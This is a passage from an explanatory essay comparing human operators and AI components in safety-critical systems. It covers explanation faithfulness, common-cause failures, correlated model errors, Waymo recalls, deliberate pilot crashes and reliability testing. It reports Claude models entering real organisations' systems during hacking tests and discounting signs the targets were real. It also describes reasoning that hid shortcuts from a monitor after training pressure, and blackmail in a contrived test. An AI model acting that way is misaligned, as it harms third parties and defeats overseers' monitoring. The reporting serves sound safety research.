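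These experiments are good evidence that a sincere explanation can be false, but weaker evidence about how often operators give false explanations, because an operator answering an alarm can cite a reading and a procedure, while people choosing between identical stockings have no real difference to cite.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested whether people overrate their understanding of human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes three of their experiments. In one, online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, whether an MRI scan revealed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. They then rated how well they understood the process, and in all three scenarios they rated their understanding of the human expert's process higher.

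Another group first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know. Their ratings were lower for both, but the drop was larger for the human expert, and in some scenarios the gap between the two disappeared.

The other experiments looked for the cause. Telling participants that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending raised their ratings for the human expert but not for the algorithm. Asking them to think about how they differed from a radiologist lowered their ratings for the radiologist, while the same exercise with an algorithm made no difference. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people project their own way of deciding onto other people.

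The ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision, so the experiments can't show whether human decisions are as opaque as an algorithm's. The participants also weren't colleagues of the experts they rated. A senior radiologist who has worked beside a junior one for years may have better grounds for feeling that they understand the junior's decisions.

### What giving a reason does to later behaviour

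The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that people misreport their reasons but denies that this makes them as opaque as AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who give a reason for a decision commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't.
2. Many of them adjust their later behaviour to match, so even a reason that was false at first can become a good guide to what they will do.
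3. A program that explains another program's outputs has no such effect on the program it explains.
4. Human explanations are therefore sometimes more transparent than AI explanations.

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced. Colleagues will complain about the inconsistency, and the recruiter will probably be more careful next time. Peters also cites later studies of choice blindness. In one, participants who had explained why they chose a face they had not actually chosen kept choosing it when they saw the same pair again. In another, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy, and the changed attitudes persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for them.

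This probably helps most with deliberate decisions. A tired driver who has given a good reason for driving carefully can still fall asleep. Even explicit commitments can be weak. Airline crews usually complete badly set-up landings, although their rules tell them to abandon them.

Peters's third premise, which describes a separate program that explains a finished decision, also fits some AI systems better than others. A language model that reasons in writing produces the reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can change what the model does. But the reasoning usually doesn't affect the next case, because the model's weights stay the same. Developers could store the stated reason and include it in the model's input for later cases, but they would have to check that the model followed it.

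Peters adds that an expert's hunches often began as rules that teachers explained and colleagues checked, while a network finds its own patterns in data. He claims only that people are more transparent in some cases. He knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

### Two situations that may justify asking more of AI

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard when an explanation has to include details of an AI's design. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor told the Boeing 737 MAX's stability software that the nose was too high, and the software pushed it down. One could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but that leaves out the design's reliance on one sensor, which engineers could fix. Engineers can inspect and change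 a program's design far more easily than anyone can change how a pilot's brain works, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think engineers bear more responsibility for the program's design.

The example supports building explanations into systems, but it is weak evidence about opaque AI. Boeing's software followed written rules instead of learning from data, so its engineers could read exactly what it would do if it received a false signal.

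Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard when nobody can express an AI's reasons as beliefs. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and relies on a feature such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. A tool called LIME can approximate such a network by changing parts of the input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simpler formula to the results. It might report that a network recognised a guitar by its bridge and fretboard. But the simpler formula isn't what the network computes, and it may fail on the next picture. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, which would then be unnecessary.

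Zerilli has since proposed accepting such approximations if they predict an AI's outputs at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. That is a fair test, but an explanation can pass it and still be wrong about why the AI acted. Suppose an AI component closes a tank's valve whenever its camera shows a tanker, but its behavior is explained as a response to high readings on the level gauge. If the level almost always gets too high when tankers unload, and rarely otherwise, the explanation will predict nearly every output. But if the level gets too high with no tanker in port, the explanation will wrongly predict that the valve will close.

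Hill rejects the double-standard argument, though he does not dispute that people are as opaque as AI. He thinks people's processes can safely stay hidden because they evolved together, are stable and are much the same in everyone. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no person would make.

Hill's argument is strongest when applied to AI systems in general. A single component with frozen weights is more stable than any human operator, and Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. A plant can partly meet these conditions by keeping one version in service for years.

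### What researchers can read inside a model

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network as it works, while nobody can record a brain's activity this completely. Working out what the numbers mean is harder, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to do this.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Like the shoppers, it gave a plausible explanation, but one that didn't match how it had reached the answer. The researchers could see the mismatch because they had a record of the calculation. However, their method gave satisfying insight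 into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even a partial reading of a model's internal activity can be useful. For example, probes that use this activity to predict whether the model will succeed could warn an operator that an answer is doubtful without showing why.

### How far written reasoning matches the cause of an answer

Written reasoning is much easier to read than internal activity. To test whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drove the answer, researchers can add a misleading hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the model mentioned the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer of a model with openly available weights:

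| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answer mentioned the hint in about a third of the cases, and either the answer or the reasoning mentioned it in about 88%. These figures come from a keyword search, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between reasoning and answers, but treats its keyword counts as only a rough guide. It found unfaithful reasoning across model families, though to very different degrees. Models in every family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

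A model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps. In one example, a model given a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. In another, the model skipped correct options it would otherwise have considered. A hint can therefore change the answer by changing the written steps, even if they never mention it. An investigator could use those steps to find the faulty one, but would still not know what caused it.

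Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

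If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number that the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions would have missed about four times as many, while the 61% fall in suspicious terms made the model look better behaved. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

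A model may also be able to control what appears in its reasoning when asked to, which would make that reasoning weaker evidence about the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### What safety engineers need explanations for

Engineers looking for hazards want to know how a component will behave. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) argues that people and AI are more alike in explaining past decisions than they appear, partly because human explanations convey false certainty. People and AI differ much more in explaining future decisions, and an AI whose every step could be explained in advance would probably be less capable.

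An analyst can walk through a task with a human crew and ask where it might go wrong. The analyst also knows from experience that glare hides a display and that people mix up similar valves. Analysts can't draw on similar experience for a neural network, but testers can run one far more often than a crew. If an AI component handled 300,000 varied simulated alarms without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below about one in 100,000. Fourteen crews would each need more than 21,000 runs to provide the same evidence. The tests can still miss a hazard that nobody thought to simulate.

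After an accident, investigators can replay an AI component's decision exactly if they have the input, the software version and a record of any random choices. They can then change one thing at a time, such as removing a ship from the picture, to see what affected the decision. The necessary records must be planned for in advance because, as *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out, AI systems don't automatically store information about their decisions, and people are rarely required to document theirs. Access can also depend on the supplier. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers used Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find errors in its logic until Google removed access to that reasoning.

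Nobody can replay a person's decision in this way, but investigators can ask operators what they saw and why their actions made sense to them. A questioner who has done the same job can recognise an answer that doesn't fit, and can check it against recordings and colleagues' accounts. Operators have to answer because they are accountable, but those who might lose a licence have a motive to slant their accounts. After a fatal crash like Lion Air's, investigators may have no operator to question.

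Investigators may also want to know how a component came to have a fault. Engels and Nanda (2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*) looked for the source of odd behaviours in Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. By running training experiments with another model, Olmo, they traced much of the cause to the "teacher", the model that wrote the example answers used in training. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed both behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data pass the behaviours on. Investigators couldn't run even these experiments on a pilot, who can't repeat flight school with different instructors and no memory of the first time.

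Explanations matter most for cases nobody has tested, because there are no failure rates to rely on. An operator may say they would go and look at the tank because gauges sometimes stick. The questioner also knows how gauges work, so both understand that the reason applies to a new gauge with a black dial too. A good answer doesn't guarantee good performance, though. Only one of the ten Halden crews worked out that its gauges were wrong.

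Engineers need to know which input features an AI component relies on. If removing a ship from a picture changes the output while the gauge reading stays the same, they have found a cue that will eventually cause errors. They can't rule out cues they haven't thought to remove, and these may be missing from the component's own explanation. An experienced operator is therefore usually easier to understand in untested cases than an opaque network, even though the network is easier to replay and test.

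### Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

Bonezzi and colleagues argue that it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand. Young replies that the algorithms must actually be accurate, and that clear evidence of this would do more to persuade a sceptical public. She also suggests that people trust judges without a full account of their thinking because a long and competitive career implies that their judgement is sound. A strong track record could give people a similar reason to trust an algorithm.

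The House of Lords committee would have let regulators require more transparent AI in some fields, even if it was less accurate. That can be worthwhile if engineers use the transparency to prevent errors. In an invented example, an opaque component misses 100 of 10,000 alarms and a transparent one misses 200. Engineers find that the transparent component always fails under one recognisable condition, which accounts for 120 of its misses. They send those alarms to an operator who misses one in ten, and the total falls to 80 + 12 = 92. If the condition accounted for only 100 of the misses, the total would be 110, and the opaque component would still be safer.

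The comparison changes again if testing reveals a similar condition for the opaque component, since engineers can then send those alarms to the operator without knowing why the component fails. But if the plant replaces its white dials with black ones, the record of accuracy no longer applies, and engineers need either new tests or an explanation that shows their colour doesn't matter.

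## Failures that backups miss: shared faults and deliberate harm

When engineers cannot fully explain a component or test it in every condition, they usually add a backup. The backup helps only if it still works when the component fails. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail, as when the sticking gauge disabled both the tank's AI component and its automatic trip.

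### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has two protective channels, each with its own sensor, computer and valve, and either one can prevent an accident alone. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a channel's failures that disable the other channel too. If β is 10%, the chance that both fail is

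β × 0.001 + ((1 − β) × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008 ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as before.

Shared causes now account for over 99% of the double failures. If engineers eliminated every other fault in both channels, the pair would still fail once in 10,000 demands, and a third channel with the same weakness wouldn't change that. But cutting β to 1% would reduce the pair's failure rate to about once in 91,000 demands. Engineers try to reduce β by separating the channels physically, powering them from different supplies and building them on different principles.

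Two copies of one frozen neural network give the same reading when they receive the same picture, so β is 100% for the network's own mistakes, and the second copy protects only against a broken computer. Separate cameras help when a picture is borderline, because the copies then receive slightly different images, but they don't help with the unfamiliar black dial. To guard against the network's mistakes, a plant therefore needs a different model or a backup that isn't a model.

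### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried the same remedy on ordinary programs decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The system runs them together and takes the majority answer. Airbus put two separately written programs in the flap and slat controls of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed.

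In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

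Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed on 704 of the cases, and eight failed on two of them.

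Some of the students had misunderstood the same mathematics. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer keeps only a few digits. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

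They tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. But their result means that nobody can assume that versions fail independently just because the programmers never spoke to each other. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify this assumption at very high levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, testers would need about three million demands without a double failure, which is as many as they would need to show the same failure rate for a single channel.

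Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The excess was smaller than among the students, but within each programming language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as expected, so the overall figure is poor evidence that AI programmers fail more independently than people.

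Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a trio voting together failed on 131. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which two better partners can outvote. Voting did not help against the most common mistake. Where the task required the smallest circle around three points, many programs instead computed the circle that passes through them, which is sometimes larger. When two programs in a trio made that mistake, they outvoted the one that was right, and the worst trios failed on 419 cases.

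### How often different models make the same mistake

Those experiments concerned software written by people or AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models themselves make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

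People also fall for tempting wrong answers, so above-chance agreement between models on wrong answers doesn't prove that models are more alike than people are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, based on earlier research that used other questions.

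Correlation has a direct bearing on backups. If two components each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, this is close to ρ × p, so the correlation corresponds to the beta factor. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers. If each erred on one case in ten, both would err on about one in 21, instead of the one in 100 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading model and one with openly available weights was only 0.07, which would give about one in 61. A somewhat weaker model may therefore make a better backup than a second leading model, if it is accurate enough to be useful.

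Buying AI systems from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. Suppliers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

Larger groups of models do not remove the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in a group gave the same incorrect answer, called a synchronized failure, on about 6% of medical questions on average. The rate was 9% for a group of highly capable open models that could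 consult reference documents.

Estimates based on correlations between pairs of backups can also understate how often all the backups in a large group fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. However, the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

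All of these tests used written questions or judgements, so they give no value of β for cameras in a car or gauges in a plant. Engineers would have to measure that on the actual components.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs thousands of robotaxis with shared driving software. On April 19, 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix five times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. A month later, seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June.

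Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually from late July, and its cars began entering closures again. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes three cars entering one active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

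Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and its overall crash figures are much better than those of comparable human drivers.

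Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes by following the car in front. But one driver's mistake is weak evidence that the next driver will make it, because the next may see the cones. If one Waymo misreads a closure, other Waymos are likely to misread it too in similar conditions. A fleet can therefore have few crashes overall even if several of its cars drive into the same group of road workers.

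Shared software also makes repairs faster. The other November recall concerned cars that didn't respond properly to hand signals at intersections. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, before it filed the recall. When its cars had trouble with flooded roads, every affected car had received an interim update by April 20, 2026, according to NHTSA. Driving schools couldn't retrain thousands of people that quickly, and some of those people would forget what they had learned.

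A fast software update is less useful if it doesn't fix the fault. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) recorded that every affected Waymo had received new software to stop it from passing school buses with flashing lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the agency has since opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. An update can also carry a new fault to every car at once. A company can limit that risk by sending the update to a few cars first, but the other cars then keep the old fault for longer.

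### Shared faults among people

People also share faults. At Halden, seven of ten crews missed the same deadline because their gauges gave false readings and their procedure relied on those readings. An extra crew with the same training and gauges would have been a poor backup.

Training can teach the same mistake to all of an airline's pilots. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York after the first officer's rudder movements overloaded the tail fin, killing 265 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that parts of the airline's training programme had contributed by encouraging pilots to use the rudder too aggressively.

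Hierarchy can make other crew members less useful as a check on the captain. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said it was, and neither the engineer nor the first officer stopped him. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines later introduced crew resource management, which trains junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen.

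*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) gives nuclear risk analysts a procedure for this kind of dependence, in which one human failure raises the probability of the next. The analyst first checks whether the two tasks share a plant function or system, a location, personnel, a procedure, or a short span of time. If they share none of these, the analyst leaves the second failure's probability unchanged. If the first failure makes the second certain, the analyst sets that probability to 1.

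Most of the work deals with cases between those extremes. A late first action may leave too little time for the second, which the method calls consequential dependency. A crew that has misread the situation may carry the mistake into its next decision (cognitive dependency), and two tasks may need the same operator or tool (resource-sharing dependency).

In the quick version of the method, each factor that applies adds its own chance of failure. Suppose a crew would normally fail at each of two tasks once in 100 attempts, and that failing the first adds two factors, with invented values of 0.05 for lost time and 0.10 for a mistaken diagnosis. The chance of failing the second task becomes

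1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.15

The crew then fails at both tasks about once in 650 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if the failures were independent. The detailed version of the method recalculates the second task from the changed conditions, so the analyst can also see what to fix. Current practice gives no credit for the chance that an early success makes later tasks easier.

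An operator and an AI component may well share fewer faults than two operators or two models do, because they learn differently and different things tend to be hard for each. The plant loses much of that benefit if both rely on the same gauge, or if the operator sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement.

### When a pilot means to crash

All these calculations treat failures as accidents. Someone who intends harm can wait until the backup is absent, so multiplying the separate failure probabilities greatly underestimates the risk.

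On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed an Airbus A320 in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit and could not get back in through the reinforced door, which airlines had fitted to keep hijackers out. Investigators or safety agencies have attributed at least four other airliner crashes since 1994 to a pilot's actions of this kind, two of them in the face of serious dispute:

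| Year | Flight | Deaths | Official findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc 630 | 44 | Moroccan investigators found a deliberate act |
| 1997 | SilkAir 185 | 104 | US agency thought it deliberate; Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion |
| 1999 | EgyptAir 990 | 217 | US agency blamed the relief first officer's control inputs, without giving a motive; Egypt disputed this |
| 2013 | LAM Mozambique 470 | 33 | Mozambican investigators found a deliberate act |
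| 2015 | Germanwings 9525 | 150 | French investigators found a deliberate act |

Airlines made very roughly half a billion flights from 1994 to 2015, so five cases come to about one in 100 million flights. The rate is about one in 170 million without the disputed cases, and about one in 80 million if Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, whose disappearance in 2014 investigators could not explain, is added to the five. If flights last two hours on average, one in 100 million flights is five cases per billion flight hours. That is five times the probability that the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft's systems, but the FAA sets no such limit for pilots.

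Days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it relaxed the advice to let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, dropped its two-person rule in 2017. A second person makes it harder for one pilot to crash a plane but can't always prevent it. In 1982, a mentally ill Japan Air Lines captain put his aircraft into a dive on approach to Tokyo. The crew struggled to restrain him, but the plane hit the water short of the runway and 24 people died.

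Screening has to find a few dangerous people among many safe ones. Suppose one pilot in 100,000 is dangerous, and a psychological test detects 90% of dangerous pilots but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 pilots, it would flag about 1,000 safe ones and probably the dangerous one. If a flag ended a career, pilots would have good reason to hide their symptoms. The Germanwings co-pilot had a history of depression, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but nobody told the airline or the authorities. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his right to fly and his income.

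Under European rules, pilots now have a psychological assessment before they start work and access to support from fellow pilots, which is meant to make it easier to ask for help. American nuclear plants use background checks and psychological assessments before giving workers unescorted access, and supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying changes in behaviour.

### Models that discounted signs of the real world

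AI has no known equivalent of a pilot's wish to die, but a model can knowingly take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the incidents had a shared cause.

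Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. It changed its view after a more careful study found biased reasoning, in which models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task although it could do harm.

The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, though it continued in most reruns. Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not meaningfully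 change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents were therefore more like a pilot taking a reckless risk to finish a job than like the Germanwings crash. Recklessness can be just as dangerous to its victims, and an error rate measured on ordinary tasks would not reveal a tendency toward either recklessness or deliberate harm.

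The rate of such incidents depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's first report, from July, covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in six runs, or one run in about 23,500. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in a single run, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in about 69 million, which is close to the rate for pilots, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity for such an incident. The six runs also came from tests that asked for attacks and switched off the usual safeguards, whereas airline pilots are not asked to crash. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported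 by the UK AI Security Institute in August, that neither figure includes.

There were warning signs for the models, as there had been for the Germanwings co-pilot. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours, but its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe they could become. Afterwards it repeatedly put the same model back into similar situations. In one simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so we can't tell from this test what they would do in a real one.

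Deterrence also works differently for humans and AI. The risk of losing their licence, reputation or life can discourage pilots from cutting corners, but it doesn't deter a pilot who intends to die. A model has no career to lose, so developers rely on training and on limiting what it can access. One dangerous pilot can be grounded and reveals little about an airline's other pilots, but every copy of a dangerous model has the same tendency, which makes one copy a poor choice to monitor another.

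A separate monitor can also share the weakness. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but that one set of monitors, which relied on the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Without a connection, a model can't reach the internet whatever it has concluded about its surroundings, but someone has to check that the connection is off.

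## The evidence required before a person or an AI is put in charge

In Britain, a 17-year-old can qualify to drive alone after a practical test of about 40 minutes. An AI driver would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show from its record alone that it kills no more than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. The human test can be much shorter because the examiner already knows a great deal about human learners, so the difference need not reflect prejudice against machines.

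### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component has the same small probability p of failing on every mile, hour or demand. The chance that it completes n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Testers who have seen no failures can't conclude that p is zero, but they can rule out large values. They usually look for the value of p that would have left only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

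After n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The amount of testing therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One failure in 100 alarms | 300 alarms |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| One death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

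HSE's best case for an operator is one failure in 100, so a plant could show in a few days of simulation that an AI component does as well on the simulated alarms. The FAA limits a catastrophic failure condition to one per billion hours, and no test can show that a system meets that limit.

Even a component that is safe enough to pass may not get through the test without a failure. A car that averages one death per 100 million miles has only a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed rises to about 470 million miles.

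### How the argument developed

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

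Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. Even if the trend had continued perfectly, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging gives diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones left to find are those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

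They preferred a different calculation, in which an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. That is a third of what the 95% rule requires, but just as impractical.

The best-known figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show statistically that they are at least as safe as human drivers, based on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

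Measuring a self-driving car's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, because testers would have to see about 96 deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles. If it were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

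A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is feasible, but a fleet that large would already be carrying the public. Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, after regulators had let them onto the road.

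### What makes the burden lighter

Testers can count injuries or crashes, which happen more often than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a self-driving car would have to go 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. To draw a conclusion about deaths from these counts, testers have to assume that a crash is as likely to kill when an AI is driving as when a human is. If an AI driver had half as many crashes, but each was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50%.

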